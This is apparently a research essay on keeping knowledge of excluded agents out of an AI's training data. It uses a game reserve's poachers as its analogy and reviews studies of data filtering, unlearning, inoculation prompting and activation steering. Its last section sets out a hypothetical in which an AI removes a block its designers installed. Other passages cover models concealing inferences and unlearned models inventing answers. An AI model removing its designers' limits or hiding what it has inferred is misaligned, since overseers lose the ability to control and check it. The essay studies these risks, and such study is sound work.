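Shuffling matters because models readily learn meaningless connections. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five open models on facts about fictitious people. One set of facts paired people's cities with the languages spoken there, and another paired their countries with arbitrarily chosen programming languages. The models saw both facts for a fifth of the people and had to rank ten possible answers for the second fact about the rest. Llama 3 8B always ranked the correct spoken language first. It ranked the assigned programming language an average of 0.77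 places from the top, compared with 4.5 for guessing. Four examples per group could be enough for a model to learn an arbitrary connection. Models didn't always do so (Qwen 2 7B was at chance when cities were paired with the wrong languages), but they did often enough to produce false alarms.

Suppose the poacher records happen to contain more entries about fence repairs than the quiet ones do. A model trained on the poacher records might then generate text about intruders without having learned anything from the herds. The shuffled records contain the same entries, so a model trained on them would generate text about intruders too.

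Real records can't be regenerated without the poachers, so a shuffled copy also has to serve as the quiet set. Shuffling also removes the effects of weather and season, but reordering nights only within the same month keeps most of the seasonal pattern.

### Questions that don't give the answer away

After training, the designer asks each model about the reserve without showing it any records. The first questions should be open, such as "What might explain the nights when several herds run?" A list of options that includes intruders can plant the idea, as Dan's list of obstacles did. Each question needs a fresh conversation because earlier questions can also plant the idea.

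The test is whether the sets differ, so the designer compares the probability that each model gives to an answer involving intruders, as Treutlein and colleagues did with the coins. If there are five models per set and the training made no difference, the chance that all five poacher-trained models would score above all five quiet-trained ones is 1 in 252. That figure holds only if the designer chose the question in advance.

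A model's answers are still weak evidence about what it has inferred. As the confidentiality instructions in *Trilemma* became stricter, the share of Alice's and Carol's agents that revealed the secret fell from 71% to 29% and then to 1%. Yet under the strictest instructions, agents guessed at other people's motives in at least 63 of 82 runs. Ordering an AI not to mention poachers would probably also make its answers less informative without reducing what it knows.

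### Tasks that only the hypothesis can solve

The designer therefore also needs tasks that a model can do well only if it has made the inference, with a separate task for each grade of reconstruction that matters.

Forecasting shows whether the model has learned that the herds' flights are correlated. Suppose that nine of the ten herds have fled on an unpatrolled night. The odds that poachers are present are then about 38 to 1, and the tenth herd should flee with probability 59.5%. A model trained on the quiet or shuffled records should forecast 45%. But direct links between the herds, with no hidden cause, would also produce a forecast of almost 59.5%.

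The designer can test whether the model treats the cause as an agent by giving it the earlier case, in which the brightly lit cars now carry tourists, and adding that everyone in the area has known about the change for months. Poachers would return on half of those nights, so each herd should flee with probability 0.5. A model that has learned only that lights keep the disturbance away should still predict 0.4. The training records include no such night, so the model cannot have memorised the answer.

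A planning task can show whether the belief affects the model's choices. In the task, the reserve has to move some rhinos by truck, and the model can either publish a timetable or keep the nights of the moves secret at a small extra cost. Secrecy is worth the extra cost only if somebody might read the timetable. Models trained on the quiet records may also prefer secrecy, because they have learned from other training data that people hunt rhinos, so once again the designer should count only the difference between those models and the ones being tested.

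### Searching for a stand-in

The simulation also records when the poachers came, so the designer can look for a variable inside the model that tracks them. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal state. Here it would predict whether poachers were present on a given night, using the model's internal state as it processes that night's records.

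A successful probe proves little on its own, because going with the majority of the herds is already right on 73% of unpatrolled nights, and a probe could learn to compute that majority itself. The designer should run the same kind of probe on the shuffled-trained models, and suspect that a variable stands in for the poachers only if the probe does clearly better on the poacher-trained ones. The designer should then alter the suspected variable directly. If it stands in for the poachers, turning it up should raise the forecasts for all ten herds together, and turning it down should lower them.

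Searching for something that resembles the model's existing representation of a poacher may fail. Wang, Engels and colleagues examined the vectors that made Gemma treat a code name as a real city or function. The vectors barely resembled the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's internal states for the real name and for the code name. Retraining from a different random start also gave a noticeably different vector. Checking which words a vector made more likely helped them interpret the one from a model trained to make safe choices, which made words for caution more likely in several languages, but it didn't help with the vectors for cities or functions. The designer should therefore judge a candidate by its effects and repeat the search for every trained copy.

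A model may also contain a stand-in for the omitted agents that it doesn't use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models had difficulty applying new patterns from the prompt, even when they represented those patterns internally. The strongest closed models were unreliable at a similar task. If a probe detects a stand-in for the poachers but the model doesn't use it in its forecasts and plans, a later model, or the same model with a different prompt, might still use that information.

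### Interpreting the results

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Labelled-trained models fail the questions and tasks | The test is too weak to show anything |
| Quiet-trained models suspect poachers as much as the others do | The idea comes from general knowledge, not from traces |
| Shuffled-trained models suspect poachers more than quiet-trained ones | The wording of the records gives the poachers away |
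| Poacher-trained models only forecast the herds better | They have linked the herds or formed an unnamed stand-in |
| Poacher-trained and storm-trained models both suspect intruders | They take any shared cause for an agent |
| Poacher-trained models name intruders but fail the tourist and timetable tasks | They have an association, or a belief they don't apply |
| Poacher-trained models alone pass those tasks | They treat the cause as an agent, whatever they answer when asked |
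| Only labelled-trained models differ from quiet-trained ones | The test found no inference from the traces |

A quiet-trained model that suspects poachers is a problem, even though the records did not cause the suspicion. If the designer excluded poachers to keep the AI from planning around them, the exclusion has failed, and cleaning the records further would not fix it.

The worst result is for a model to pass the timetable task while denying that anyone else enters the reserve. The model might be unable to report what it has learned, as GPT-4o perhaps was with Axolotl, or it might be concealing it. The test doesn't distinguish these cases, but in both the designer can no longer check whether the exclusion is working by asking the model.

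### What a negative result leaves open

Failing to find the inference is weak evidence of its absence if it happens only occasionally. Bob's agent considered the right explanation in 8 of 38 runs. At that rate, an auditor who examined ten runs would have about a 9% chance of never seeing it.

The training method can also hide an ability. When Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of Gemma, it learned almost nothing it could use on the out-of-context questions about cities and functions, but when they fine-tuned a single well-chosen layer, it did well on the functions and passably on the cities. Someone who tried only the first method would have reported that the model couldn't reason out of context. The designer should try several methods and make sure that the models trained on labelled data pass the test with each one.

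A result for one model doesn't carry over to a stronger one. GPT-3.5 could not tell biased coins from fair ones when asked, but GPT-4 did this very well after the same training. Treutlein and colleagues also didn't let their models reason in writing, which a deployed AI can usually do at length. Evans calls recent findings on how many facts newer models can combine internally a notable update on earlier work. A designer would have to repeat the test for each new model, with and without written reasoning.

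A model might behave differently if it recognises the test. About a quarter of the agents in *Trilemma* suspected that their world was artificial, and a simulated reserve would probably seem at least as artificial. Suspicion made no clear difference to how often those agents deceived their colleagues, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Suspicion could matter more in this test, since a model might reasonably take a simulated poacher less seriously than a real one.

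The design also starts from a model that already knows about poachers, so it can't show whether a learner would come up with the idea on its own. Testing that would require a model whose training data never mentioned the subject. The closest available are models trained on filtered or historical text.

Most of the design doesn't apply to distant superintelligences, since they leave no traces to include in one set of records and leave out of another. The designer could still compare models trained with and without text about the Fermi paradox or simulated worlds, and give both groups a planning task in which the right choice depends on who might be running the simulation. If neither group took that possibility into account, that would show only that the models had not yet thought of the argument or had not found it convincing.

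## What removing subjects from training data has achieved

In 2026, several research groups trained language models on data with some subject removed and compared them with models trained on all the data. None of the groups removed an agent, but their results show how well deletion works for a topic, a fact, or everything written after a certain year.

### Medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a bioweapon, because models small enough for their budget would not have learned that knowledge even from unfiltered data.

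Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label medical tokens. They either blanked out those tokens or left them readable but stopped the model from learning to predict them. The classifier removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on how strictly they set it.

Filtering tokens is more precise than discarding whole documents because about 77% of the documents contained medical tokens. A second classifier, which judged whole documents, flagged 18% of them, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Discarding them would remove a lot of harmless text and still leave the medical remarks in the other documents.

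The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their performance dropped slightly in biology and not at all in subjects further from medicine. When Rathi and Radford asked one of these models how adults get botulism, its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

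The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale. An unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model with blanked tokens, and about 1/30 to match the largest with filtered documents. The factor of 7,000 exaggerates the difference in accuracy, because prediction improves slowly with computing power. If ten times the computing power cut the error by a tenth, a 7,000-fold reduction would make the error about 50% larger. Still, if the filtered models had been working out medicine from biology and chemistry, we would expect the larger ones to do this better and the gap to narrow.

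Probes of the filtered models' internal states still separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes of unfiltered models, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The filtered models were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating tokens they had been trained on from tokens they hadn't. The models could also use this distinction. After some training in refusing medical questions, those with blanked tokens refused new ones twice as often as unfiltered models did, and still answered ordinary questions. This ability is close to the first grade of reconstruction, which is a noticed anomaly.

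### Single facts

Single facts proved harder to remove. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. They deleted every sentence that named both the city and the country, and sentences that named only one of them if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times. Removing every mention of a more common name, such as France, would have distorted the rest of the data.

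A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% on 601 facts in a collection of freely licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts in Wikipedia.

These averages understate the filter's effect. The unfiltered Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the targeted facts, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those, or about 40%. But the filtered model also got about 160 facts right that the unfiltered one had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think this is because deleting Warsaw, for example, removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

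The same method worked much better on grammar. English speakers say "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of such pairs. When trained without the sentences that use words like "anymore" in this way, it did so in 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Viral proteins

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies data filtering in models that learn to fill in hidden amino acids in proteins, which are chains of amino acids, much as a language model fills in words. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of all sequences. The widest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, or 4.8% of sequences.

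The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins, which made up 0.88% of the sequences, but keeping their lookalikes. The last column gives the change in correlation between the predicted effects of mutations on a viral protein and laboratory measurements.

| Parameters | Extra error on viral proteins (bits per amino acid) | Change in correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.009 | +0.001 |
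| 35 million | 0.03 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.11 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.18 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.25 | −0.124 |

Performance on other proteins hardly changed. As with medicine, the gap widened with scale, because the unfiltered models improved faster.

The filtered models could still predict a good deal about viruses. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Proteins from other organisms therefore accounted for roughly a third of the improvement, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). The largest filtered model was also nearly as good as its unfiltered counterpart at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds, with precision only 2.8 percentage points lower.

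Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added error in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 650-million-parameter model, filtering added only 0.012 bits of error per amino acid for influenza A. Filtering tended to increase error most for the families that the unfiltered models predicted best, so a small increase may mean that the unfiltered model had learned little about that family. The influenza result therefore doesn't show that the filtered model inferred influenza proteins from other proteins.

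### Why the results differ

The filters left very different amounts of related material in the training data. Rathi and Radford removed a whole field along with its vocabulary, while Sindlinger and colleagues left in tens of thousands of sentences about countries like France. Sindlinger's team also estimated which training sentences most influenced each answer. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten most influential sentences for each answer named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because a model trained on many sentences about one capital will give that capital whenever it is asked for one.

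Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their search missed some names written in unusual forms.

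Even a perfect filter leaves in related data that has the same structure. In the protein study, filtering out viral proteins harmed predictions of how a mutation affects a virus's fitness more than predictions of whether the protein stays stable. This would make sense if the same physics keeps viral proteins and other proteins stable. To remove more of this shared structure, Maiwald and colleagues also deleted similar sequences from other organisms, which were more than four times as numerous as the viral ones. This raised the largest model's extra error from 0.25 to 0.37 bits per amino acid.

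Fine-tuning on permitted data can also restore some of the ability lost to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their most heavily filtered large model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral mutations improved enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved after the same fine-tuning, so it stayed ahead.

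In the reserve, the neighbouring data would be records of herds running from lions or low-flying aircraft. A model that learns from these how fear spreads through a herd has much of what it needs to predict how the herds respond to poachers.

### Models that stop at a date

Removing everything written after some year allows a different test, because researchers know what people later discovered. GPT-1900, TypewriterLM and Talkie-1930 are three models trained this way. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens of English text, nearly all of it from digitised library books. They compared the three models on school science questions and on historical events.

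| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Easy school science | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the models before they were trained for conversation, and guessing would give about 25%. For the event scores, the researchers described an event and asked the versions trained for conversation to explain it and give the year. The table uses the more lenient marking, which accepts a wrong year if the answer adds correct information.

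Historical models have an advantage in predicting how people of their period wrote. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie-1930 was best at assigning high probability to the answers people of the time wrote, ahead of a modern model with 72 billion parameters. When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones could not compete with commercial systems.

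### Giving a model the anomaly without the theory

Researchers can give a historical model a task much closer to inferring an excluded agent. They pick a theory that appeared after the model's training text ends, describe the observations that older theories could not explain, and ask the model what might account for them.

One candidate is the photoelectric effect. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, but dim blue light may do this even when bright red light doesn't. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of light as a wave, so they expected bright enough light of any colour to work. In 1905 Einstein explained the effect by supposing that light carries its energy in packets, and that a packet of blue light has more energy than a packet of red light.

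GPT-1900's developer used this effect, along with radioactive decay and the glow of hot bodies, to train the version of the model described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. The model had to work out why its nineteenth-century physics failed, and was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher. The developer chose the stage of training with the highest score, so 0.58 probably overstates the model's ability. If the rewards favoured answers closer to modern physics, they would also have steered the model towards it.

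Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder version. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives his question as whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model's data would include one anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had been writing about since 1859. It would also include some of the steps towards the answer, since Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued by 1911 that gravity bends light.

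The historical models are far too weak for us to learn much from a failure on this test. GPT-1900 gets barely a third of easy school science questions right. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, gets 77%, and the much more capable frontier systems of 2026 have proved major open conjectures in mathematics. Developers also can't train a frontier-sized historical model, because old text is scarce and nobody can write more of it.

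*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) offers a way to test the strongest models instead. The model has to find the laws of an unfamiliar system of physics, state them, make predictions and review the results. Success is then less likely to come from remembering real physics.

### When leaked text looks like inference

A historical model that gives the right theory may be repeating it from its training data. The standard GPT-1900 base model was trained on some text from after 1900, according to the documentation for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. The developer built the physics models on a version with extra training on physics texts from before 1905, described in *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that hot bodies emit energy in packets. A model trained on physics texts up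 to 1905 may therefore suggest packets of energy because Planck's idea was in its training data, which would leave a shorter step to Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect.

The other historical models also leak information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie-1930 correctly identified who was US president in 1936. TypewriterLM gave answers that mentioned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's answers to library catalogues, which can date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a pre-1913 text if the journal began before 1913.

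A low score on later events can understate how much later text leaked into the training data. TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events from its own period, even though many of them must have been in its books. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its score of 0.6% implies that about 3% of later events were in its data. The true share could be higher, because a few stray books would cover an event less fully than a whole collection does, making it harder to recall.

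Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, found that tests of a model can miss contamination entirely. Liu wanted a Classical Chinese model whose training data stopped at 1840, but the books carried no dates, so Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When the resulting model was given the Qing emperors' reign names in order up to the one current in 1840, it supplied the next one.

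Liu then re-dated the books and trained a new model with 983 million parameters, which no longer made this mistake. It also predicted accounts of events after 1840 much less accurately than accounts of earlier ones, as a model with that cutoff should. But the data still contained at least four whole books from after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a medical editor writing in 1924. A search for signs of later text that the cleaning had not used found them, but none of Liu's tests of the model had revealed them.

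Even a small risk of leakage matters when real inference is unlikely. If a model of this size had a 1% chance of working out a theory for itself and a 5% chance of repeating it from leaked text, a correct answer would be about five times as likely to come from the leak. An auditor who tests for excluded agents faces the same problem, because a model that names poachers after training on edited records may be repeating one report that the editors missed.

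### What carries over to excluded agents

All these studies removed facts, topics or periods, which then had no further effect on the data the model received. But excluded agents keep affecting new data. For example, poachers change how the herds move, and a filter for text about poachers would not remove the log of those movements.

Removing text about the agents should still make them harder to identify. The models in the City 50337 experiment already knew about Paris, whereas a model that has never read about poaching has no such knowledge to use. It may well reach a wrong conclusion, as the medical model did about botulism.

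The protein study suggests what happens when evidence from the excluded source keeps arriving. At 0.25 bits per amino acid, one viral protein 300 amino acids long gives an average of 75 bits of evidence for the unfiltered model's predictions over the filtered one's. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, even the largest matched its unfiltered counterpart after at most 0.4% as many tokens as in its original training. The computing cost less than $80. An AI that learns from the herds would probably take longer because it sees only the poachers' effects. It would also learn to predict the herds more easily than it would learn what a poacher is.

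Rathi and Radford warn that a capable model might learn a missing subject without being retrained, from a few examples it finds with a search tool. They also think the trend towards wider gaps could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and Maiwald and colleagues' had 3 billion, so neither study can rule this out for a frontier system.

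The filtering results are least informative about distant superintelligences. Nobody could work out the cause of botulism by argument alone, so a model's ignorance of medicine doesn't show that it would stay ignorant of something it could infer that way. The anomaly test is more relevant. Talkie-1930's training text predates the Fermi paradox (1950) and should contain much speculation about life on other planets but little or nothing about superintelligent machines. A researcher could ask the model why nobody has visited Earth and see how close its answer comes to the idea of distant superintelligences.

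## Choosing a response when the exclusion leaks

A designer who finds that an AI could infer the poachers, or already has, can change the AI's data, its permitted models, its task or its defences. Every option makes the AI somewhat less accurate or less useful, and the example of the reserve with two herds is simple enough to show by how much.

### Changing the records

The rangers could report only one herd a night, alternating between the two. The herds' tendency to flee together then disappears from the data, and the evidence gap falls from 0.00115 bits a night to zero. But the AI can no longer predict one herd from the other. With both herds in its data, it could learn that the second flees on 52% of the nights when the first does, whereas now its best forecast is 50%. This loss in forecasting ability is also 0.00115 bits, because the gap for models that treat the herds as unrelated equals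 the mutual information between the herds. Any edit that removes this evidence therefore removes the AI's ability to make the better forecast.

A drop of two percentage points is small, but if the herds fled with probability 0.9 on poacher nights and 0.1 on other nights, the forecast would drop from 82% to 50%.

The table compares some other edits. The last column assumes that the hidden cause starts 100 bits behind.

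| What the AI receives | Evidence gap (bits a night) | What the AI loses | Nights to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 0.00115 | Nothing | 87,000 |
| One herd a night | 0 | Predicting one herd from the other | never |
| Nightly total for both herds | 0.00115 | Which herd fled | 87,000 |
| Weekly total for both herds | 0.00009 | Forecasts for single nights | 1.1 million |
| Full records with a quarter of entries reversed at random | 0.00007 | Four-fifths of the information about what each herd did | 1.4 million |
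| Full records with one entry reversed on 2% of nights, chosen to cancel the correlation | 0 | Predicting one herd from the other | never |

Nightly totals keep all of the evidence because they still show how often both herds fled or both stayed. Weekly totals combine the nights and keep only a thirteenth of the evidence.

Random noise gives little protection for the amount of data it corrupts, and it protects less when there are many records. With 100 herds, reversing a quarter of the entries raises the break-even point only from about 50 nights to about 420.

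The targeted edit falsifies far fewer records, only about seven nights a year. The herds do the same thing on 52% of nights, so the designer picks one in 26 of those nights at random and reverses one herd's entry, which brings agreement down to 50%. But the edit removes only the correlation the designer measured, and an AI that later gets footage from an unedited camera will find nights when the records are wrong.

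Any of these edits can fail if traces of the poachers remain elsewhere in the data. If the poachers' visits come in runs, alternating the herds leaves the earlier gap of 0.002 bits unchanged, since a bad night for one herd predicts a bad next night for the other. If the AI also has the log of randomised patrols, data from even one herd gives 0.029 bits per patrol night in favour of poachers over storms. The designer can withhold the log, but then the AI can't advise on patrols, which may be the advice the rangers most want.

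### A permitted variable that absorbs the anomaly

The designer could instead leave the records unchanged and forbid the AI from inferring hidden causes. The AI then loses 0.00115 bits every night, and the residual stays in the data, where a later, less restricted model could find it.

A crude permitted variable, such as the single hidden switch described earlier, avoids that loss, and the poacher hypothesis never gains probability relative to it. But the variable gives the AI a stand-in for the poacher, so this option is no use to a designer who can't tolerate an unnamed variable.

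The AI should have to infer the switch's setting. If the designers instead fill it in each night from what the rangers know, the AI will see that no patrol night is ever bad, whereas storms would make half of them bad. Each patrol night then gives one bit of evidence against storms, so a poacher hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind catches up after 20 patrol nights instead of about 350.

Letting the switch depend on patrols would also explain this pattern. But if the intruders avoid the full moon and follow the rhinos too, the switch must also be allowed to depend on the moon's phase and the rhinos' location. A switch with enough of these dependencies predicts as well as a model of a poacher.

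Language-model training offers some evidence that a supplied explanation can keep a model from learning something else. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of an unwanted trait while the prompt explicitly asks for that trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives the calculation. Let A be the logarithm of how many times more probable the instruction makes a response. The reward left for training to explain is then

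r − βA,

where r is the reward without the instruction and β is a constant that sets how strongly rewards change the model. Suppose the training signal favours giving a certain response 8% of the time, and the model would normally give it 1% of the time. If the instruction alone raises that to 8%, training has nothing left to teach.

According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), inoculation works only if the instruction fits the trait, and the model may still show the trait when something in the prompt triggers it. Inoculating a model against writing Spanish also changed how strongly it learned to write in capitals, for unclear reasons. By analogy, an AI trained with a note that some nights are disturbed might ignore the disturbances only when it sees the note.

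In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) built the absorbing variables into the network. They trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Every article used the same 500 neurons, plus its own random set of 100 "sink" neurons from a pool of 8,000. A fact that appears in only one article ends up in that article's sinks, because other articles' updates rarely disturb them. Once the sinks predict the fact, no error remains to train the shared neurons on it.

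When the researchers switched off an article's sinks, the model kept facts that also appeared in other articles but lost most of the facts found only in that one. A model trained without the article could also predict the article-only facts that remained, so it must have inferred them from related text.

This design would suit a case where poachers had entered only one of many reserves. The designer could give each reserve its own sinks and switch off the sinks for the affected reserve after training. If poachers were active in most reserves, their effects would appear in many sources, and the shared neurons would learn them.

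### Erasing the inference after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that a model asked indirect questions can reconstruct a deleted fact from related ones, so developers have to remove the supporting knowledge as well. For poachers, that would include much of what the AI knows about snares, patrols and the price of horn.

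Unlearning also damages harmless knowledge. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) includes a question about why corrupt border officials put travellers at risk. One unlearned model began a sensible sentence and then repeated the word "here". The unlearned models' answers in this set of examples all scored 1, while the original model's scored at least 7.

The model may also invent a replacement for what it has forgotten. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods in *Unlearners Can Lie*. None met their standard, which required a model to forget the material, consistently admit having forgotten it, and stay reliable on everything else. A model trained with the best method overall made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks. An AI that has forgotten poachers might similarly make up a reason for the herds' behaviour, and the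 rangers might act on it.

Erasure also may not last. Ghosal and colleagues found that fewer than ten steps of further training could reverse ordinary unlearning of the Harry Potter books, though their own design resisted this. An AI that keeps training on the herds' movements could similarly relearn what the designers erased.

### Narrowing the task

Some tasks don't depend on the anomaly. A model that treats the ten herds as unrelated correctly predicts that five will flee on an average night. But it predicts that all ten will flee on the same night about once every 2.8 years, when this actually happens about every eleven months. The rangers could safely use the model to estimate how much fodder the herds need, but not to decide how many staff to keep ready for the worst nights.

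An AI trained to predict the full records lowers its error by learning the correlation, even if the rangers later ask it only narrow questions. The designer therefore has to narrow what training rewards, for instance by scoring the AI only on its forecast of the average and not showing it the same night's movements in advance. The reserve then loses any other use it might have had for the AI.

Narrowing gives up the least usefulness when the excluded agents are distant superintelligences, because nobody has found a task for a limited AI that requires thinking about them. It fails if the AI ends up reasoning about them anyway.

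### Allowing the hypothesis

Finally, the designer can let the AI believe in poachers and guard against the consequences. The AI then keeps all its accuracy and can advise on patrols. If the worry was that published forecasts would help poachers, the reserve can delay publication. If the worry was that the AI would make plans about people, staff can review every plan that depends on where people will be.

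Each danger needs its own defence, and some have no good one yet. A designer can reduce the risk of coerced explanations by not giving the AI preferences about the hidden causes of what it senses. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably safe while it models a hostile superintelligence in detail. *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* suggests that even an ideally efficient agent would contain "daemons", internal processes with goals of their own, and would have to use some of its resources to defend itself against them. If so, the defence would need resources for as long as the agent runs.

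### How good is good enough

Yudkowsky holds that an exclusion need only be good enough for its purpose, so it is acceptable for the AI to know a little about the excluded agents and to predict everything else slightly less well than it could.

In the reserve example, the right response depends on how accurate the AI must be and what the exclusion is meant to prevent. The AI needs a stand-in for the poachers if it must predict the herds perfectly, but not if it can be off by a percentage point. And if the designer only wants to stop the AI from making plans about people, a variable for bad nights may do no harm.

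This seems right for an AI that stays as its designers built it, but it doesn't settle whether a more capable AI would keep the limit. Yudkowsky treats that question as unsolved.

### Would an AI remove the block?

In September 2024, the LessWrong user Lorec argued in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* that a capable AI would remove the block. The argument is a story about an AI that has become slightly smarter than the people who made it, and who have successfully given it humane goals. It has six premises:

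1. Even an AI with a limited task will end up thinking about distant superintelligences.
2. It can't take for granted that its creators are who they seem to be, because it isn't human and has to check.
3. It notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values.
4. It suspects that aliens installed the block and are posing as its creators.
5. It feels obliged to remove the block to settle the suspicion, and it can.
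6. From then on, its defences develop in ways the designers don't control, so their work on the exclusion was wasted.

In the story, the AI gets the idea from Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt a bandit whose slow replies suggest that he is somewhere beyond Earth. The designers could keep such books from it. Lorec answers that an AI too fragile to visit a library would be a poor place to practise alignment methods meant to work more widely. That objection matters only if the designers are building the AI for practice, rather than just to get the task done. Even without novels, though, the Fermi paradox could lead a capable AI to think about aliens.

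An AI that cares about humans and knows how little it resembles them could plausibly need to check on its creators, but removing the block on thinking about distant superintelligences wouldn't help it do so. They leave no traces in the data, so an AI that can think about them freely still has no observation that distinguishes real programmers from impostors.

Some experiments have tested whether a model would notice a block. Researchers can add a concept to a language model's internal state while it runs, a technique called activation steering. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told models that this might happen and asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, detected and named the added concept about 20% of the time when he added it in the right place and at the right strength. Fonseca Rivera and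 Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found that seven open models detected added concepts at most 8.1% of the time before special training. After training, the best model detected 95.5% of them, with no false alarms.

That training did not produce a general sense that something was wrong. In one model, detection fell to between 1% and 9% when the researchers used methods that produced quite different directions in its internal state. An exclusion also removes something instead of adding it, and Gu and colleagues found that models seldom reported a gap left by unlearning. Still, these models are much weaker than the one in the story, and the strongest models did best in Lindsey's experiments, so a designer should assume that a superintelligence would notice the exclusion.

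The AI's suspicion of aliens is a weaker step in the argument. To suspect them, the AI has to reason about what distant superintelligences want and how they might deceive it, which the exclusion was meant to prevent. The argument therefore applies only to exclusions that leak, though many real ones would.

The suspicion also has to be strong to justify removing the block. According to Lorec, the AI may correctly see that its creators appear to have installed the block to protect it. Suppose it gives probability *p* to the alternative, that aliens installed it. Keeping the block leaves the AI under the aliens' control if they did install it, while removing it exposes the AI to the same kind of control if they didn't. When the two harms are equally likely to follow and equally bad, removing the block makes sense only if *p* is above one half. The AI in the story removes it anyway, because it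 feels morally obliged to be rid of the suspicion. A designer could try to give an AI a different attitude to small doubts.

The designer could also tell the AI that the limit exists, so that finding it isn't a surprise. The explanation would have to be vague, since a full one would reveal the excluded agents. The designer might say only that some subjects are dangerous to think about.

A model can notice an intervention and still fail to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The versions trained to detect steering gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals did, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models produce nonsense, which didn't count as the intended answer. The extra training had also weakened the models in general, so the result doesn't show that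 noticing steering makes a model more vulnerable to it.

Models sometimes resist steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, giving a much better answer that still included an irrelevant law of optics. It successfully corrected itself like this in 3.8% of trials, and in 14.8% when prompted to stop if it went off topic. Four smaller models stayed below 1%.

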